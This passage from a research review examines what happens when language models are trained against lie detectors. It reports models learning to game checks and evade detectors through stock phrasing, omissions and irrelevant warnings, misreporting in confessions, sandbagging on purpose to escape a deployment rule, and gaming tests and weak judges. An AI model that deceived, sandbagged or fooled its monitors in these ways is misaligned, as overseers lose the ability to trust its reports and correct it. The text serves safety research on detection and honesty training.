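Cundy and Gleave mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods. With DPO, the model trains only on the dataset's fixed pairs of replies. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies of its own to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time.

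The table shows three of the trained models, with the detector's catch rate during labelling.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85 per cent of replies once the detector's catch rate fell below about 75 per cent. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed under 25 per cent at realistic catch rates.

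The model that lied in 93 per cent of its replies can't have been choosing its lies at random. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

At a catch rate of 57 per cent, the expected reward for lying at random is 0.29, well below the reward of 1 for a truthful reply. Lying at random would beat telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. The model must have found lies that the detector usually missed, and almost all of its replies did score below the threshold used in training.

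DPO gives a model much less opportunity to learn which lies will pass the detector, because it doesn't train on scores of the model's own attempts. When the detector catches 82 per cent of lies, the formula makes the lie the preferred reply in about 23 per cent of pairs. The DPO model lied less often than that, so there is no sign that it learned which lies would pass.

Accuracy and exploration were two of the three factors that decided the outcome. The third was how far training let the model move away from its starting point. GRPO maximises

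J = R − β·D(π‖π₀)

where R is the reward, D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model π differs from a reference model π₀ in the replies it is likely to give, and β sets the cost of that difference. With a catch rate of about 70 per cent, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies. At the lowest setting, every reply followed the same template, opening with a note about responding with caution and then the words "Initial reports suggest". With a catch rate of about 90 per cent, β mattered much less.

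Many of the evasive replies scored below the training threshold but well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

#### Changed answers

Cundy and Gleave scored these replies by running the detector on the original model's activations, not the trained model's. Their results therefore show that training changed what the models said, but can't show that it changed their internal representations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can also leave a model with activations that mislead detectors.

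In one example of a changed answer from the follow-up, an activist called Sarah asks how her protest against a technology company is going, and the model's instructions reveal that the company has obtained her personal data. One trained model told her about the leak, and the detector scored its reply 0.0043. Another said that everything was going well, and its reply scored 1.0000. A third praised her work and warned that she had overlooked police patrols and counter-protesters, but didn't mention the leak. Its reply scored 0.0009, lower than the honest one. The detector may have learned to associate lying with reassurance, in which case an irrelevant warning would be enough to evade it.

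Anthropic also points out that penalizing detected lies could teach a model to leave things out, because a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can hide a good deal without asserting anything false.

#### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The follow-up used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest. This is encouraging, but the measure can improve either because a model lies less or because its lies become easier to detect. Retraining the probe on the trained models' activations left the rates about the same.

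Giving a low reward to every reply the detector flagged worked about as well as using expensive labellers. This method led to 10 to 20 per cent undetected deception at catch rates of 90 per cent or more.

A high catch rate brings few false alarms only when the detector was trained on similar data. In the original experiment, raising the catch rate from 68 to 91 per cent increased the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In the follow-up, a detector trained on MASK and used on DolusChat had to flag more than 30 per cent of truthful replies to reach a 90 per cent catch rate on Qwen models. A detector trained on other models' replies did worse still on training data made up of an 8-billion-parameter Llama's own replies, flagging more than half of the truthful ones at high catch rates.

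Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' broad probe caught a median of 40 per cent of lies from models trained to keep a secret, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. These results suggest that a model trained against such a weak detector with a method like GRPO would probably learn to evade it.

### What the three views predict

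If all four failures depend on one signal, a developer has only one detector to protect. Training that penalised sycophancy through that signal might also reduce sandbagging and strategic deception. But training that made the detector unreliable for sycophancy could also make it unreliable for the other three failures.

If the signals are mostly separate, training that makes the sycophancy detector unreliable would do less harm, since a sandbagging detector would use a different signal. But training a model to be honest in situations where it shows one of these failures may not make it honest in the others. A developer could produce a model that corrects its users' mistakes and still fails tests on purpose.

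On the sceptical view, training could suppress whatever the detector tracks, even if that is not the gap. Training against a probe that responds to fiction, for example, would teach a model to avoid fiction. Cundy and Gleave's detector relied partly on the wording of replies, and the model's stock opening at low β seems to exploit this.

Pandey's anti-sycophancy training left the truth signal intact, but ordinary post-training moved truth directions apart in Ying and colleagues' models. Developers therefore have reason to retest their detectors after any substantial training, whether or not it involved a detector.

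To test the first two predictions directly, researchers could penalise a model for sycophancy alone, then measure whether it sandbags less and whether a sandbagging detector still works on it.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

One proposal is to use a detector only to test finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with an example in which one in ten training methods produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. In the example, 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass the test. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

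Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass. If a small change is enough to make each failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, nearly all 100 will pass. Still only about ten will be aligned, so the test will no longer help the developer identify them.

The calculation for testing finished models is sound, but the one for training depends on how easily a misaligned model can learn to pass. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that the post goes too far in describing training against a detector as doomed, since accurate detectors and a high β led to honest models. In another counterexample, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the reward in training a model to hallucinate less. Goodfire, the company behind the work, reports that hallucination fell without side effects and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. A model trained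 not to make things up may have less to gain from evading the detector than one whose raters prefer lies.

Discarding models that fail also requires more training. In the example, only 18 of the 100 models pass, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. If 1 per cent of methods worked, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to about 2 per cent. The methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying another would help little.

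*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends a compromise: train on some measures and reserve others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on one probe spoils that probe but not uncorrelated ones, so the danger is in using up every reliable method. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that developers who train against a probe should keep it fixed, because doing so will probably let them fit a new one afterwards.

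These arguments all hold only if the reserve detectors fail for different reasons from the one used in training. If one signal underlies all four failures, two probes on the residual stream are unlikely to be independent, even if researchers trained one on sycophancy and the other on sandbagging. Comparing answers with and without pressure would be a better reserve, since it doesn't use activations.

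### Staying close to an honest model

The KL penalty seems to work because evasion requires unusual replies. A model that must stay close to an honest reference model can't easily adopt a strange template for every answer. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly found that combining sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties could produce honest models on coding tasks where models were prone to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs.

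The method's results depend on how honest the reference model is. Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned their reference model on the preferred replies, some of which were lies. In the follow-up, reference models that deceived more tended to produce final models that deceived more. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the researchers could not tell whether this effect was larger or smaller than the effect of the reward model's preference for undetected lies.

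The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also limits what it can learn, because it discourages new ways of solving problems as well as new ways of lying. Cundy and Gleave doubt that their setting would be practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower values of β, the weight on that penalty.

### Rewarding accurate self-reports

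Another approach uses no detector and rewards the model for admitting what it did. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model gives its normal answer and then, on request, a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for accuracy, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and confesses therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing.

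OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about one in eleven if it broke them in half of cases, but nearly half if it broke them in 10 per cent.

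A model could lie again in its confession, because the reward model that grades confessions can also be fooled. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then has a higher expected reward. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the relevant line of code. If the reward model accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

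In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained the model on tasks that specified the length of each sentence, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

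The argument is weaker where an admission is hard to prove. The judge can check a false word count against the text, but may have no evidence of a hidden motive. In later results from Barak and colleagues, confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but omitted its reason, which was to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50 per cent. Without that reason, the admission does not distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

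It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues report that training mainly turned statements of uncertainty about a violation into clear admissions. A model that had become more thorough without becoming more honest would show the same change. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether the training stopped it.

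Confessions can't reveal a sincere hallucination, because the model doesn't represent the claim as false. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. Confessions also report misbehaviour without preventing it. Their advantage here is that the reward doesn't involve a probe, so a developer could still use one to check both the answer and the confession.

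#### Whether honesty about facts spreads to hidden goals

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to admit simple factual errors, then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models scored 0.98 out of 1 for detection of these objectives, a measure that combines the share of real objectives found with the share of detections that were correct. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. This transfer is consistent with different kinds of dishonesty having something in common.

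The training also teaches the model to answer wrongly, because the training data show it giving a wrong answer half the time before admitting it. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions that it had answered correctly before training. After training on wrong answers that it would never have given on its own, it got 48 per cent of the questions wrong. They conclude that the method is suitable only for auditing, where a developer can train a copy of a suspect model, question it and throw it away.

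They also tried a version that used the model's own mistakes. Errors fell to 11 per cent, close to the untrained model's rate, but the honesty mostly no longer carried over to other tasks. In one test, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer and told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on mistakes that weren't its own confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points. That model was also much worse at admitting a hidden goal, such as getting a student's email address while acting as a tutor.

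One possible explanation is that a model's own mistakes are often hallucinations, so admitting them doesn't teach it to report a gap. Chaurasia and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing mistakes that GPT-4.1 rarely made with ones it made most of the time. Transfer was equally poor for both, which counts against the explanation. But GPT-4.1 did sometimes give the rare wrong answers, so it may not have represented them as false. The researchers couldn't check this because the model's activations are not public.
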